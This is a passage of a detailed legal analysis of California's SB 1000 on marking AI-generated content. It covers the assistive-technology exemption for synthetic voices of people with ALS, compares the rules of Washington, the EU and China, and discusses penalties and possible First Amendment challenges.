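A person who speaks through a machine has a better reason than Finch for not wanting a mark. Suppose a teacher in Fresno can no longer speak because she has ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Before she lost her speech, she recorded herself reading sentences aloud to train software on her voice. Now she types what she wants to say, and the software speaks it in a close copy of her old voice. Apple's Personal Voice, introduced in 2023 for people at risk of losing their speech, works this way.

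Software of this kind fits the Act's definition of a GenAI system because it generates synthetic audio that resembles the recordings it learned from. An older device that only plays back recorded words is outside the Act because it doesn't generate audio. Without an exemption, the developer would have to mark the teacher's speech as far as technically feasible.

A mark would hardly matter when she orders coffee, because nobody at the counter could hear it. Sound from a loudspeaker can carry a watermark but not an attached record. The mark would matter more when she posts a recorded lesson, because the file could contain a full record. From 2027, the display duty could require large platforms to show that hidden mark as a visible label on her voice.

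### What Disability Rights California objected to

Disability Rights California raised the problem in a letter of June 9, 2026, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The group wrote that AI voice tools "function as a substitute for natural speech" for people with ALS, cerebral palsy and similar conditions, who use them to deal with service providers, take part in professional and public discussion, and talk with friends.

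One objection was that a mark could misdescribe "human-authored speech as synthetic content". A record stating that an AI system created the audio would be technically correct, because the Act concerns the sound, but none of the required entries would show that the teacher chose every word. The experiments on labels give some reason for concern, since several found that an AI label made people less willing to believe true claims. Those experiments used pictures and text, not voices, so they don't show how listeners would treat her. The developer could add an entry stating that the user wrote the words, but the Act doesn't require one.

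The other objection was that a mark could reveal a disability. If the teacher's synthetic voice is good enough, a stranger who receives a voice message from her may not realize it is synthetic. The mark would name the provider and the system, and if the provider sells only speech devices, its name alone could reveal her disability. An employer who checked her recorded job application for a mark could learn about her condition before meeting her.

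Disability Rights California suggested exempting audio-based assistive technology. The final law gives the group more than it asked for over the next two years, but no permanent exemption.

### How the answer changed

The versions of the bill on CalMatters treat the teacher's software in four different ways.

| Version | Rule for accessibility products | Effect on the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Exempt if primarily marketed and intended for accessibility, and designed to prevent people from saving the output | No marks, but probably no saved voice messages either |
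| March 26 | No exemption | Marks on her audio |
| June 9 | No exemption; the mark must state whether the system is designed primarily as assistive technology | Marks that identify her software as assistive |
| August 21 (final) | Exempt until January 1, 2029; the June rule applies afterwards | No required marks until 2029, then marks that identify her software as assistive |

The February condition on saving made sense because audio that nobody can save is harder to use in a fake recording. It applied only to the extent technically feasible, so the developer would not have been responsible for a listener who recorded the loudspeaker with a phone. But the teacher might want to record a lesson for absent students, and software that let her do so would probably have lost the exemption. Becker removed the whole exemption in March, and the Senate committee gave no reason in its comments on that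 draft.

By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he was concerned that an outright exemption "could enable bad actors to avoid disclosure requirements". He added the entry on assistive technology instead. This was an odd response to Disability Rights California, because the group had warned that marks might accidentally reveal a disability, and the new entry would have deliberately pointed to one.

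Becker's concern was realistic, though. Software that can copy the teacher's voice from recordings may also be able to copy a stranger's. A scammer could use a genuine speech app to imitate someone's daughter on the phone, and if the app is exempt, the audio would not have to contain a mark. A ban on false claims of assistive status would not help, because the developer wouldn't have lied.

It is less clear how much an exemption adds to this danger. A determined scammer can already run an open-weight voice model and delete the marking step, as Finch did with its image generator. The developer of a speech app can also make imitation harder, for example by requiring the user to read randomly chosen sentences aloud. A permanent exemption could have required such a safeguard, which would have protected other people's voices without marking the teacher's.

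The committee's staff suggested in June that Becker delay the new entry to allow time to adapt existing marking technologies. The August amendments went further and delayed the whole Act for assistive systems. They also covered all assistive technology, whereas Disability Rights California had suggested exempting only audio.

### What counts as assistive technology

SB 1000 takes its definition of assistive technology from California's Welfare and Institutions Code. The definition covers any "item, piece of equipment, or product system" used to increase, maintain or improve the functional capabilities of individuals with disabilities. The item may be an ordinary commercial product or a modified or customized one. The definition also covers services that directly help a person with a disability choose, obtain or use such an item.

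This definition is very broad because it depends on how people use a product. An ordinary phone is assistive technology when a blind person uses it to read a menu. If the exemption had required nothing more, nearly every AI company could have claimed it by pointing to a disabled customer.

The exemption is much narrower because the system must be "designed to primarily function as" assistive technology. The test concerns what the developer built the system to do, so one disabled customer is not enough to qualify it, and a few customers without disabilities should not disqualify it. The Act does not define "primarily" or set a minimum share of disabled users. Useful evidence would include the features the developer chose, such as control by eye movement, and whether it tested the system with disabled people. Advertising is weaker evidence because the final text omits the February draft's reference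 to how a product was "marketed".

No state agency certifies assistive systems, so each developer has to decide whether its own product qualifies. A covered provider may not falsely claim that its system is designed primarily as assistive technology, and until 2029 a false claim carries a special penalty of $50,000 per violation. Because the ban does not mention intent, a developer with a borderline product takes a risk by calling it assistive, even in good faith, and may prefer to add the marks.

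The table applies the test to three products.

| Product | Designed primarily as assistive technology? | Until the end of 2028 | From 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated speech device with a generated voice | Yes | No mark required | Mark with "yes" in the new entry |
| A general voice-cloning service that the teacher uses | No | Mark required | Mark with "no" in the new entry |
| An app that describes images for blind people | Yes, if its developer built it mainly for them | No mark required | No mark on text; a mark with "yes" on speech that the app generates |

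**The speech device** is the easiest case if its maker also built the voice software. A speech feature on an ordinary phone should qualify too, because the test applies to the GenAI system, not the phone. If the maker instead rents its voices from a general voice-cloning company whose servers generate the audio, the device is clearly assistive but the company's system is not. As with the greeting-card app, the exemption then depends on whether the "system" is the model or the product around it. If it is the model, the cloning company has to mark the teacher's speech today.

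The exemption depends largely on the product rather than the person using it. If the teacher types the same sentence into a general service that mostly serves advertisers and podcasters, the service has to mark the audio, even though her need is the same as with the dedicated device. Its provider could build a separate version for disabled speakers, with its own controls and safeguards, and argue that this is a different system. Adding a new sign-up page to the same product would be weak support for that argument.

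The image-description app has less at stake. A blind man might use it to find the can of soup on a shelf. Written descriptions never need a mark. If the app generates its own speech, that audio will need a mark from 2029, even though he will probably be the only person who hears it. A general chatbot that can also describe pictures would not qualify for the exemption, even if many blind people rely on it.

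### What happens in 2029

The exemption ends on January 1, 2029. The ordinary rules will then require the developer of the teacher's speech device to offer a verification tool, mark her audio and follow the licensing rules. The Act does not require the developer to mark older recordings.

The new entry will apply to every covered provider, including Harbor, whose video generator is unrelated to disability. Most marks will therefore contain a "no", so each "yes" will be more informative.

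A "yes" partly answers the objection about misdescribed speech. Someone who reads that an assistive system created a voice message has good reason to think a person chose the words. But the Act does not clearly require a large platform to display that entry beside its notice that the lesson is AI-generated. If the platform shows only the notice, most listeners will never see the entry.

The same "yes" makes the privacy objection stronger. Most people would conclude from it that the speaker has a disability, although it isn't proof, since a relative or an engineer may be testing the device. The teacher can't prevent this by turning the mark off, whereas the owner of a new phone will be able to turn off the phone's own marks.

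The consent rule for verification tools offers some protection, because California's privacy law defines personal information to include facts that someone could reasonably link to a particular person. If the recording contains the teacher's name or recognizable voice, there is a good argument that the "yes" is personal information about her. The tool would then have to hide it unless she had agreed to its display.

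This protection has two weaknesses. If a tool shows every "no" and hides every "yes", a blank entry reveals the answer, so the tool would have to hide the entry in all cases. The rule also restricts only what the tool displays, so the "yes" would still be in the file, and anyone with an independent C2PA viewer might be able to read it.

The 2029 change could also make it harder to keep scammers out of speech apps. While the exemption lasts, this Act allows a developer to ask new users for proof of a speech disability. Once it ends, the ban on demanding unnecessary personal information will apply to the app, and the check would appear to be illegal because nothing in the Act requires proof of disability. Read literally, the ban might even stop the app from requiring a recording of the user's voice, which it needs to copy that voice. A court would probably reject that reading, but it is less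 certain to allow the disability check.

The entry may also affect which products people choose. Until 2029, the teacher has a reason to prefer a dedicated device, because its developer need not mark her speech. After that, she may prefer a general service, because its marks will read "no" and name a company whose customers mostly have no disability, so the law would steer her away from products designed for her.

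### A comment to a state board

The entry could help the teacher in a public meeting. SB 1159, a bill on AI-generated participation in government, became law on the same day as SB 1000, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 1159* (2026). Its June version provided that AI systems are not "persons" with a right to comment or request records. It also let public bodies use the Act's verification tools to determine whether AI was present, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026).

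Suppose the teacher sends a state board a recorded comment in 2029, and a clerk's tool identifies the audio as created by an AI system. The clerk still can't tell from that result whether a person wrote the comment. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, feared that an agency could declare a person to be an AI and leave the comment out of the record. In June, the committee proposed amendments that would have protected people who use AI to participate on their own behalf, including through assistive technology, as long as they did not submit far more than an ordinary person would. The committee defined assistive technology the same way SB 1000 does. A "yes" in the mark would help the teacher show that this protection applied to her.

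She would therefore want the entry in a comment to the board but might not want it in a job application. A rule that let the speaker decide each time would suit both. The Act lets her decide only whether a verification tool may display personal information, not whether the mark contains the entry.

Disability organizations seem to have said little in public about the exemption since the signing. CalMatters does not list Disability Rights California among the bill's supporters, although the August amendments temporarily met its main request. These groups may have more urgent concerns. The introduction to the California Disability Leadership Alliance's disability policy report, *2026 State of the State* (2026), concentrates on poverty, the cost of housing and health care, and the federal government's retreat from disability rights. It also argues that disabled people get too few accommodations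 for taking part in government meetings. The Legislature still has time to change the 2029 entry or extend the exemption before anyone's voice is affected.

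## The same video under the laws of Washington State, the European Union and China

Harbor Video offers its generator worldwide, so it has to follow other rules besides California's. Suppose someone uses the generator to make a 20-second clip in which a real finance minister stands at a podium and announces that every bank in the country will close for a week. The minister never said this. The user downloads the clip and posts it on a large social media site.

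In California, Harbor has to mark the clip and offer a tool that reads the mark, and from 2027 the site has to show users what the mark indicates. The Act places no duty on the person who posts the clip. (Laws on fraud, defamation or elections may also apply, but they are a separate matter from marks and labels.)

Senator Becker said that SB 1000 aligns California with international disclosure regimes. The minister clip is a useful test of that claim because Washington State, the European Union and China have different rules on who must label it and how.

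### Washington: a copy that changed before it passed

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1170* (2025) began as a near copy of SB 942. It defined a covered provider in almost the same words, including the threshold of one million monthly visitors or users. A state House report describes a version that also required a latent disclosure and the option of a manifest one.

A Senate committee then removed most of this. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report*, the committee's amendments struck the latent disclosure, the verification tool and the definition of "manifest". The committee replaced them with a duty concerning provenance data that applies only as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable".

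Governor Bob Ferguson, who had asked for the bill, signed it on March 24, 2026 (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*). The signed law keeps the Senate's wording on what is reasonable. *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (Axios, 2026) reports that either a watermark on an image or data embedded in the file could be enough. Washington therefore seems to have dropped the manifest disclosure as a separate duty before California's version took effect.

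Axios reports that companies must offer tools to help people detect AI-modified content, but the Senate committee had deleted the detailed rules for such a tool. The Legislature may have restored some of those rules or settled on a looser requirement.

Whether the law covers Harbor could depend on how it counts users. Summit Law Group's *What Lawyers and AI Companies Need to Know About Washington's HB 1170* describes a covered provider as one whose system has over a million monthly users and is publicly accessible to consumers in Washington for personal use. The Senate committee's version counted only users within the state. If Harbor has five million monthly users worldwide and 200,000 in Washington, it meets the first test but not the second. Washington has about eight million residents, so the second test would require roughly one user for every eight residents.

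Harbor can use the word "commercially" to make an argument about cost that SB 1000 removed in California. Another Senate committee exempted governments, video games, interactive experiences, and systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression. Under that exemption, a dedicated upscaler would need no mark in Washington, but its status in California is unclear.

The law is not enforceable until February 1, 2027, when the Attorney General can begin to sue under it, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page *Informing users when content is developed or modified by artificial intelligence*. It imposes duties on large AI companies, so the person who posts the minister clip has none.

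### The European Union: a hidden mark from Harbor, a visible label from some users

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Harbor is a provider, so it must mark the clip in a machine-readable format that lets others detect it as AI-generated. This duty applies no matter how many users a provider has, and it covers companies outside the EU that offer their systems there.

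A deployer must disclose a deepfake in a way that people can see or hear without a tool. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give an example very close to the minister clip, a generated video in which someone resembling a politician gives a speech. The test is objective, so the deployer need not have meant to deceive anyone. A public relations agency that makes and posts the clip must label it and cannot rely on Harbor's hidden mark.

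A private individual may have no such duty. The Commission says in its guidelines that the rule does not cover people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional, so the exemption would not cover a person who makes such clips for a channel with advertising income. But an anonymous prankster could post the minister clip without a label and still comply with Article 50, which is a large gap in a rule intended to reduce deception. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the exemption more narrowly.

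If the clip evidently satirizes the minister's policies, the agency still has to disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The ordinary rule applies if part of the audience could take the clip for news.

The social media site is not a deployer if it only distributes the clip. The Commission strongly encourages such sites to preserve marks and labels. Article 50 does not require them to, though other EU law on platforms may.

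Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gave generators already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. That deadline has passed. Deployers got no similar extension for labeling deepfakes, but they do not have to label content published before August 2, according to Paul, Weiss' law firm summary *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026).

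Article 50 contains little detail about how to mark a file. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can sign voluntarily, provides the details. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate. By November 18, 103 organizations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the section for providers, according to the Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026).

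For the minister clip, the code calls for two kinds of mark, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Harbor can use a single technique instead only if it proves that the technique works at least as well. It also has to test whether its marks survive cropping, compression, screenshots and someone filming the screen. California's Act doesn't mention testing, but a provider would find it hard to know whether a mark is "extraordinarily difficult to remove" without testing it.

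The code also deals with several problems that SB 1000 leaves open. If the user changes the minister's words with a second company's AI editor, that company must make its best efforts to keep Harbor's metadata, provided it has signed the code. If Harbor closes and nobody replaces its detector, Harbor must give the detector to the authorities so they can still check old files.

By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable. They could share one detector or add a readable signpost to each file identifying which detector to use. Interoperability would help the Los Angeles reporter more than anything in SB 1000, since the reporter might otherwise have to try 200 tools. It would not help with generators whose makers ignore the code and use private watermarks.

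### China: labels from the service, the platform and the user

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. The measures require explicit labels that people can perceive and implicit labels in the file's data. These correspond closely to the manifest and latent disclosures in California's original Act.

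If Harbor offers its generator to the public in mainland China, it must put an explicit label on the minister clip's opening frame and keep the label in the downloaded file. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, requires the lettering's height to be at least 5 percent of the picture's shorter side and the label to stay on screen for at least two seconds. In a standard high-definition video, the letters must be at least 54 pixels high. Harbor must also add metadata that identifies the clip as AI-generated and gives the company's name or code and a content number. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

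The user can ask for a copy without the explicit label. Harbor may supply one if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labeling and Harbor records who received the copy and keeps that record for at least six months. Under California's old option, by contrast, the video had no label unless the user chose one.

Anyone who posts the clip has to declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labeling function. Unlike in the EU, private individuals are not exempt. The platform must then check the metadata and add one of three notices:

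- the clip is AI-generated, if the platform finds an implicit label;
- it may be AI-generated, if the platform finds no implicit label but the user declares it;
- it is suspected of being AI-generated, if the platform has neither but detects an explicit label or other traces of AI.

The third notice can apply to a screen recording that has lost its metadata, while California's platform duty cannot. Because the notice depends partly on statistical detection, some genuine videos will probably get it too.

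The Measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to provide tools for doing so. California considered banning removal software in AB 853 but dropped the ban. The Chinese rules do not require Harbor to offer the public a verification tool, so a viewer depends more on the platform.

### The four regimes compared

| | California | Washington | European Union | China |
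|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Makers of publicly accessible generators of any size; large platforms from 2027 | Makers of generators with over 1 million monthly users | Providers of any size; professional deployers | Services offered to the public in China; platforms; people who post |
| Hidden mark | Required, with five entries | Embedded data is one way to comply | Required; the code calls for signed metadata and a watermark | Required in metadata; watermark encouraged |
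| Visible label | Platform notice from 2027, based on hidden data | Apparently no separate duty | Required from professional deployers of deepfakes | Required from the service by default, and from platforms |
| Verification tool | Free and public | Required in some form | Free under the code, with possible fees for heavy use of small providers' tools | Not required for the public |
| Text | Not covered | Apparently not covered | Covered, with exceptions | Covered |
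| Main exceptions | Minor modifications; video games; assistive technology until 2029 | Governments; games; some enhancement tools | Standard editing; law enforcement; lighter rule for art and satire | Copies without a visible label on request |
| Penalties | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Lawsuits under the Consumer Protection Act | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Set by other Chinese laws |

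Becker's claim holds up well for hidden marks. California, the EU and China all require them from generators of any size. Deleting the million-user threshold moved California closer to the other two and further from Washington, which had copied the threshold from California. SB 1000 also requires marks to work with recognized standards, which is close to the EU's requirement that marks be interoperable.

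The claim is much weaker for visible labels. SB 1000 abolished California's optional label less than two months after the EU began requiring professionals to label deepfakes, and a year after China's rules took effect. In Becker's defense, the EU doesn't require providers to offer a label either, and the code only encourages them to build in the option. But the EU requires the agency that makes the clip to label it, while California's Act requires nothing of the agency. California relies on the platform's notice instead. That is closer to China's approach, but California lacks China's backup of labels from the service or the user.

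The laws also differ over which edits require a mark. The EU exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. California's fixed list of minor modifications seems to allow recoloring a traffic light without a mark, but that edit would be hard to justify under the EU exemption.

Under Article 50, how good a mark has to be depends partly on the cost of implementation. California's Act makes no such allowance for cost, so the two founders with 20,000 users would find it harder to justify a weaker mark on those grounds there than in the EU. They are too small to be covered by Washington's law.

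EU law is also clearer about open models. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a generator and offers it under a new name becomes the provider of a new system, which would settle Finch's status. Article 50 doesn't cover a model released only as a component, without the rest of an AI system. Alder might therefore have no obligations under Article 50 if it published only the weights, while California's Act seems to treat offering weights as offering the system.

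### Could one design satisfy all four?

Harbor could produce a single file that meets its own duties under all four laws. It would add the metadata China requires, then a signed C2PA record with California's five entries. It would also add a watermark that leads to a stored copy of the record. The content number required in China could also serve as California's unique identifier. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, wrote that C2PA is the only technology that meets the EU code's criteria for signed metadata. Washington's law would probably require nothing more in the file.

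The clip would also need a visible label for China. Harbor could put one on every clip it makes, since none of the other laws forbids this, but a customer in California might prefer a competitor whose videos have no caption. An English caption would not be enough, because the Chinese standard requires the Chinese word for "generated" or "synthesized". A label that also suited European viewers would need both languages, or the Chinese wording beside one of the EU's official icons. It would be simpler to vary the label by the customer's location.

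The verification rules are easier to satisfy together. Harbor could meet the strictest rule on each point with a tool that is free for everyone, accepts both files and web addresses, and deletes uploads immediately after each check. The code also requires the tool to show, as far as technically feasible, whether a result comes from metadata or a watermark, and California's Act allows this.

Harbor needs different account rules in China and California, even if the files are identical. To give a Chinese customer a copy without a visible label, Harbor has to record who received it. California's ban on demanding unnecessary personal information has no exception for records kept for Chinese regulators.

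The design can also fail after the clip leaves Harbor. Chinese platforms must add their own name or code and a content number to the metadata of AI-generated files. If a platform does this without updating the C2PA record, checking software in California could report a mismatch even though the platform followed Chinese law. Recompression could also cause a mismatch. The reporter could still use Harbor's watermark to find the original record, but would have to work out whether the mismatch came from a routine label or from someone changing the minister's words.

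## Penalties, lawsuits and possible challenges

Suppose Harbor offered its video generator in California for 30 days without a verification tool. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels (the lawyers who represent California's counties) could sue under the Act, but the Los Angeles reporter could not. The final text on CalMatters sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day that a covered provider is in violation separately, so Harbor would owe $150,000. If Harbor lost, it would also have to pay the government's reasonable attorney's fees, but it could not recover its own fees under the Act if it won.

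Local governments can sue too, so enforcement does not depend only on the Attorney General's priorities. City attorneys already bring cases over AI images. For example, the Assembly's June analysis cites a 2024 complaint by San Francisco's city attorney against websites that turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

### How the amounts add up

The table shows what 30 days of one breach would cost under the text. The last column assumes one violation per day, or a single violation where the Act has no daily rule.

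| Who | Example of a breach | Penalty per violation | Does each day count separately? | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered provider | Offers no verification tool | $5,000 | Yes | $150,000 |
| Large online platform, from 2027 | Shows users no provenance data | $5,000 | Yes | $150,000 |
| Capture device manufacturer, from 2028 | Sells a new phone that cannot mark recordings | $5,000 | Yes | $150,000 |
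| Third-party licensee | Ignores a notice of noncompliance | $5,000 | The text omits licensees | $5,000 or more |
| GenAI hosting platform, from 2027 | Knowingly offers a generator that adds no marks | $5,000 | The text omits hosts | $5,000 or more |
| Covered provider, until the end of 2028 | Falsely claims that its system is assistive technology | $50,000 | Yes | $1.5 million |

The Act sets the penalty "in the amount of" $5,000, not up to $5,000, so it gives a judge no express power to impose less because a company is small or made an honest mistake. If the two founders with 20,000 users had never heard of SB 1000 and still had no tool on December 5, 2026, they would owe $335,000 for 67 days. A full year would cost $1.825 million, which would probably bankrupt them but have little effect on a company with billions in revenue.

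It is unclear whether breaking two duties on the same day counts as one violation or two. If Harbor had neither a tool nor marks for 30 days, the penalty would be $150,000 under the first reading and $300,000 under the second.

The text also leaves unclear whether each unmarked file is a separate violation. Harbor would argue that the daily rule means violations are counted by day, so it would owe $5,000 for a day's violations however many clips it made. The state could reply that the marking duty applies to "any" image, video or audio content, so every unmarked file is a violation, and that the daily rule covers continuing failures such as a missing tool. If the founders' 20,000 users each made one unmarked picture in a 30-day month, the penalty would be $150,000 if violations were counted by day and $100 million if they were counted by file.

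A court would probably hesitate to fine a two-person company $100 million for a month of pictures. The federal and state constitutions forbid excessive fines, and one that large would be easy to challenge. But the state could still threaten to count each file as a separate violation to get a better settlement.

### Licensees, hosts and the missing injunction

SB 942 imposed the $5,000 penalty only on "a covered provider that violates this chapter", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*. In 2025, AB 853 added duties for platforms, hosts and camera makers and changed this wording to "a violator", which SB 1000 kept. The natural meaning of "a violator" includes a licensee such as Finch, the startup that deleted Alder's marking step.

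The daily rule is narrower and lists only covered providers, large online platforms and capture device manufacturers. If Finch ignores Alder's notice for a year, it can argue that it has committed one violation as a licensee, or two if failing to report counts separately. It would then owe $5,000 or $10,000, possibly less than the cost of fixing the model. The state could answer that Finch breaks the duty to stop anew each day, but the Legislature's listing of three groups suggests that it left the others out on purpose. If Finch is also a covered provider, the daily rule applies and Finch could owe much more.

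Until September 29, public lawyers could also ask a court for an injunction ordering a licensee that had lost its license to stop using the system. The August amendments to SB 1000 deleted this remedy. The Act now contains no express power to seek an injunction against anyone, so a city attorney can seek penalties from Finch but cannot rely on the Act for an order taking the website down.

California's Unfair Competition Law may fill this gap. It lets public prosecutors, including district attorneys, sue businesses over unlawful practices, and it lets courts grant injunctions. Cooley's *California’s New AI Laws Focus on Training Data, Content Transparency* (2024) explains that, according to legislative commentary, prosecutors were expected to use it to enforce AB 2013, which covers disclosure of AI training data and has no penalties of its own. SB 1000 has its own penalties, but nothing in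 its text makes them the only remedy.

The same law might let some private parties sue. Cooley notes that a private plaintiff must have been injured and lost money or property because of the violation. A company that paid a scammer after watching an unmarked fake video of its finance chief could sue, but it would have to show that it would have checked for a mark and, on finding one, not paid, which few fraud victims could prove.

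WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the legislative session, identifies only SB 1119, on companion chatbots for minors, as creating a new private right to sue.

### The penalty that expires in 2029

The $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming that a system is designed primarily as assistive technology has its own section, 22757.4.1, which expires on January 1, 2029. The ban on such claims does not expire, and the ordinary penalty section will still exclude violations of it. Read literally, the Act will therefore provide no penalty for violating the ban from that date.

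This may be an oversight. The Legislature may also have thought that companies would no longer have a reason to make the claim, since the exemption for assistive systems ends the same day. But a company might still want the label to attract customers, and if lawmakers saw no further need for the ban, they could have let it expire too.

From 2029, a provider that falsely marks its system as assistive technology could still face the $5,000 penalty, even though the ban on such false claims is excluded from it. Every mark must show whether the system is designed primarily as assistive technology, so a false "yes" would break the marking duty as well as the ban, and the penalty still applies to that duty. The provider could argue that the exclusion protects it because the same statement also violates the ban. A better reading is that the exclusion removes only the penalty for breaking the ban.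 A false claim made only in an advertisement would not incur the penalty under either rule, although California's general laws on unfair competition and false advertising could still apply.

California courts have traditionally held that when the Legislature repeals a penalty, cases that have not reached a final judgment end too, unless the law has a clause preserving them. Section 22757.4.1 has no such clause. A provider that lies in December 2028 might therefore owe nothing, because no city attorney could win a final judgment before the 2029 repeal.

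Until then, a false claim can be expensive. If a voice-cloning company calls its general service assistive and omits both the marks and the tool, the exemption does not apply, because it depends on the system's actual design. The company therefore owes the ordinary penalty as well as the penalty for the false claim. The total for 30 days is at least $1.65 million.

### Lawsuits over the old rules

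Under SB 1000, a court may not let a lawsuit that began before September 30, 2026 continue if the alleged conduct does not violate the rewritten Act.

For example, a provider with five million monthly users that didn't offer the option of a manifest disclosure, or label, from August 2 to September 29 would have broken the old law for 59 days and risked a $295,000 penalty. If a city attorney sued on September 10 over the missing label option, that case must end because providers no longer have to offer it. If the provider also left out the hidden marks, the claim about the marks can continue because omitting them is still a violation. The text refers to the whole "civil action", but it would make little sense to dismiss a valid claim because it was filed in the same complaint as an obsolete one.

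If the city attorney waited until October 10 instead, the bar on its face wouldn't stop the suit, because it covers only actions brought "before the effective date". But it would be strange to allow a later suit when an earlier one is barred, and the provider would have a good defense under the same traditional rule about repealed penalties. The Legislature may have mentioned only pending cases because it assumed nobody could bring new ones.

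No public lawsuit under the Act seems to have been reported by early December 2026, so there may have been no cases to end, although government lawyers can investigate without announcing it. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 15, but on other grounds. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarizes the allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The lack of reported lawsuits under the Act is weak evidence about compliance, since the Act had applied to large providers for only four months and to small ones for about nine weeks.

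### Whether a hidden mark is compelled speech

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. A provider could argue that the act forces it to speak by making it attach a message to every picture. Two rulings against California's election deepfake laws show the risk, though those laws worked quite differently.

AB 2839 restricted the distribution of deceptively altered election material but let satirists avoid liability by labeling their work. In October 2024, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) found that the law did not use the least restrictive means of advancing the state's interest. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez later granted summary judgment to the plaintiffs, including Christopher Kohls, known online as "Mr. Reagan", and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but held that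 the law both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. The same judge struck it down in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury attributes the ruling to a conflict with federal law, not to the First Amendment. That federal law, Section 230, protects online services from liability for what other people post. California appealed on September 19, 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page from HLLI, the legal group that represents Kohls.

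SB 1000 does not ban making or posting deepfakes, and its marks do not depend on what a picture shows. A hidden mark does not change how a parody looks, which removes the main complaint about AB 2839's labels, that they could spoil a joke for everyone who saw it. The Assembly's June analysis did not list AB 2355, California's law on disclosures in AI-altered campaign materials, among the blocked laws, but that is weak evidence in the state's favor if nobody has fully tested the law in court.

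The outcome would depend heavily on which legal test a court chose. Under strict scrutiny, the test used in *Kohls*, the state has to show that no less restrictive rule would work. But since 1985 the Supreme Court has applied a much easier test to laws that require factual, uncontroversial information in commercial advertising. Such a law survives if it is reasonably related to the state's interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

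California would compare the mark to a maker's label on a product, since a company's name, a version and a date are plain facts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. The court objected that the reports forced companies to take positions on controversial matters, which SB 1000's entries do not require.

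A provider would reply that a political cartoon is not an advertisement, even if a company's software drew it. It could add that the Act requires marks on harmless cartoons as well as realistic fakes, so a narrower law would burden less speech. This is a fair criticism under strict scrutiny. But limiting the duty to deceptive pictures would require someone to judge what each picture meant, which is close to the legal problem with AB 2839. The state's case for the hidden mark seems considerably stronger than its case for the election laws.

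Some parts of the Act are more exposed than the basic mark:

- **The unique identifier.** The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets, and an identifier could help someone trace a clip to its maker if the provider kept logs. The Act does not require it to keep them.
- **The 2029 entry on assistive technology.** This could reveal that a speaker has a disability, which is much more sensitive than a software version.
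- **The platforms' notices.** From 2027, a platform may have to show that a parody came from an AI system, even if its creator and the platform would rather not. This is closer to the visible labels that Kohls fought.
- **The duties on open models.** The watercolor painter could argue that her code and weights are speech. American courts have protected source code in some cases, but model weights are less obviously a way of expressing anything.

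Platforms and hosts could also invoke Section 230. AB 2655 is an imperfect precedent for the platforms' duties, because displaying a notice is less intrusive than removing a post. Hosts may have a stronger argument than platforms, because the ban makes them responsible for models that other people upload. A provider would struggle to invoke Section 230 for pictures that its own system generates.

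A challenger might also argue that the Act is too vague. HLLI reports that AB 2839 failed partly because its boundaries for electoral harm were unclear. SB 1000 also has loose terms, such as "publicly accessible" and "extraordinarily difficult to remove". These terms concern access and technology rather than predictions about voters, so engineers can help a court apply them. The argument would be most sympathetic from a small developer who faced penalties of $5,000 a day and couldn't tell whether the Act applied.

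Overturning the whole Act in one case would be hard. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) describes a Ninth Circuit ruling on a California child safety law that required platforms to estimate users' ages. The court held that, on the record before it, it could not say that this requirement "facially" violated the First Amendment, meaning as written rather than in a particular application. An objection from one cartoonist or one host is therefore more likely to produce a limited ruling.

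A court might also strike down one duty and keep the rest. AB 853 states that its provisions are severable, so if one is struck down, the others can remain in force. SB 1000 has no such clause, though California courts can separate a law's valid parts without one. HLLI notes that the judge found no part of AB 2839 that he could save. The verification tool and the hidden mark could hardly work without each other, but a court could remove the 2029 entry without affecting either.

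### Burdens on other states

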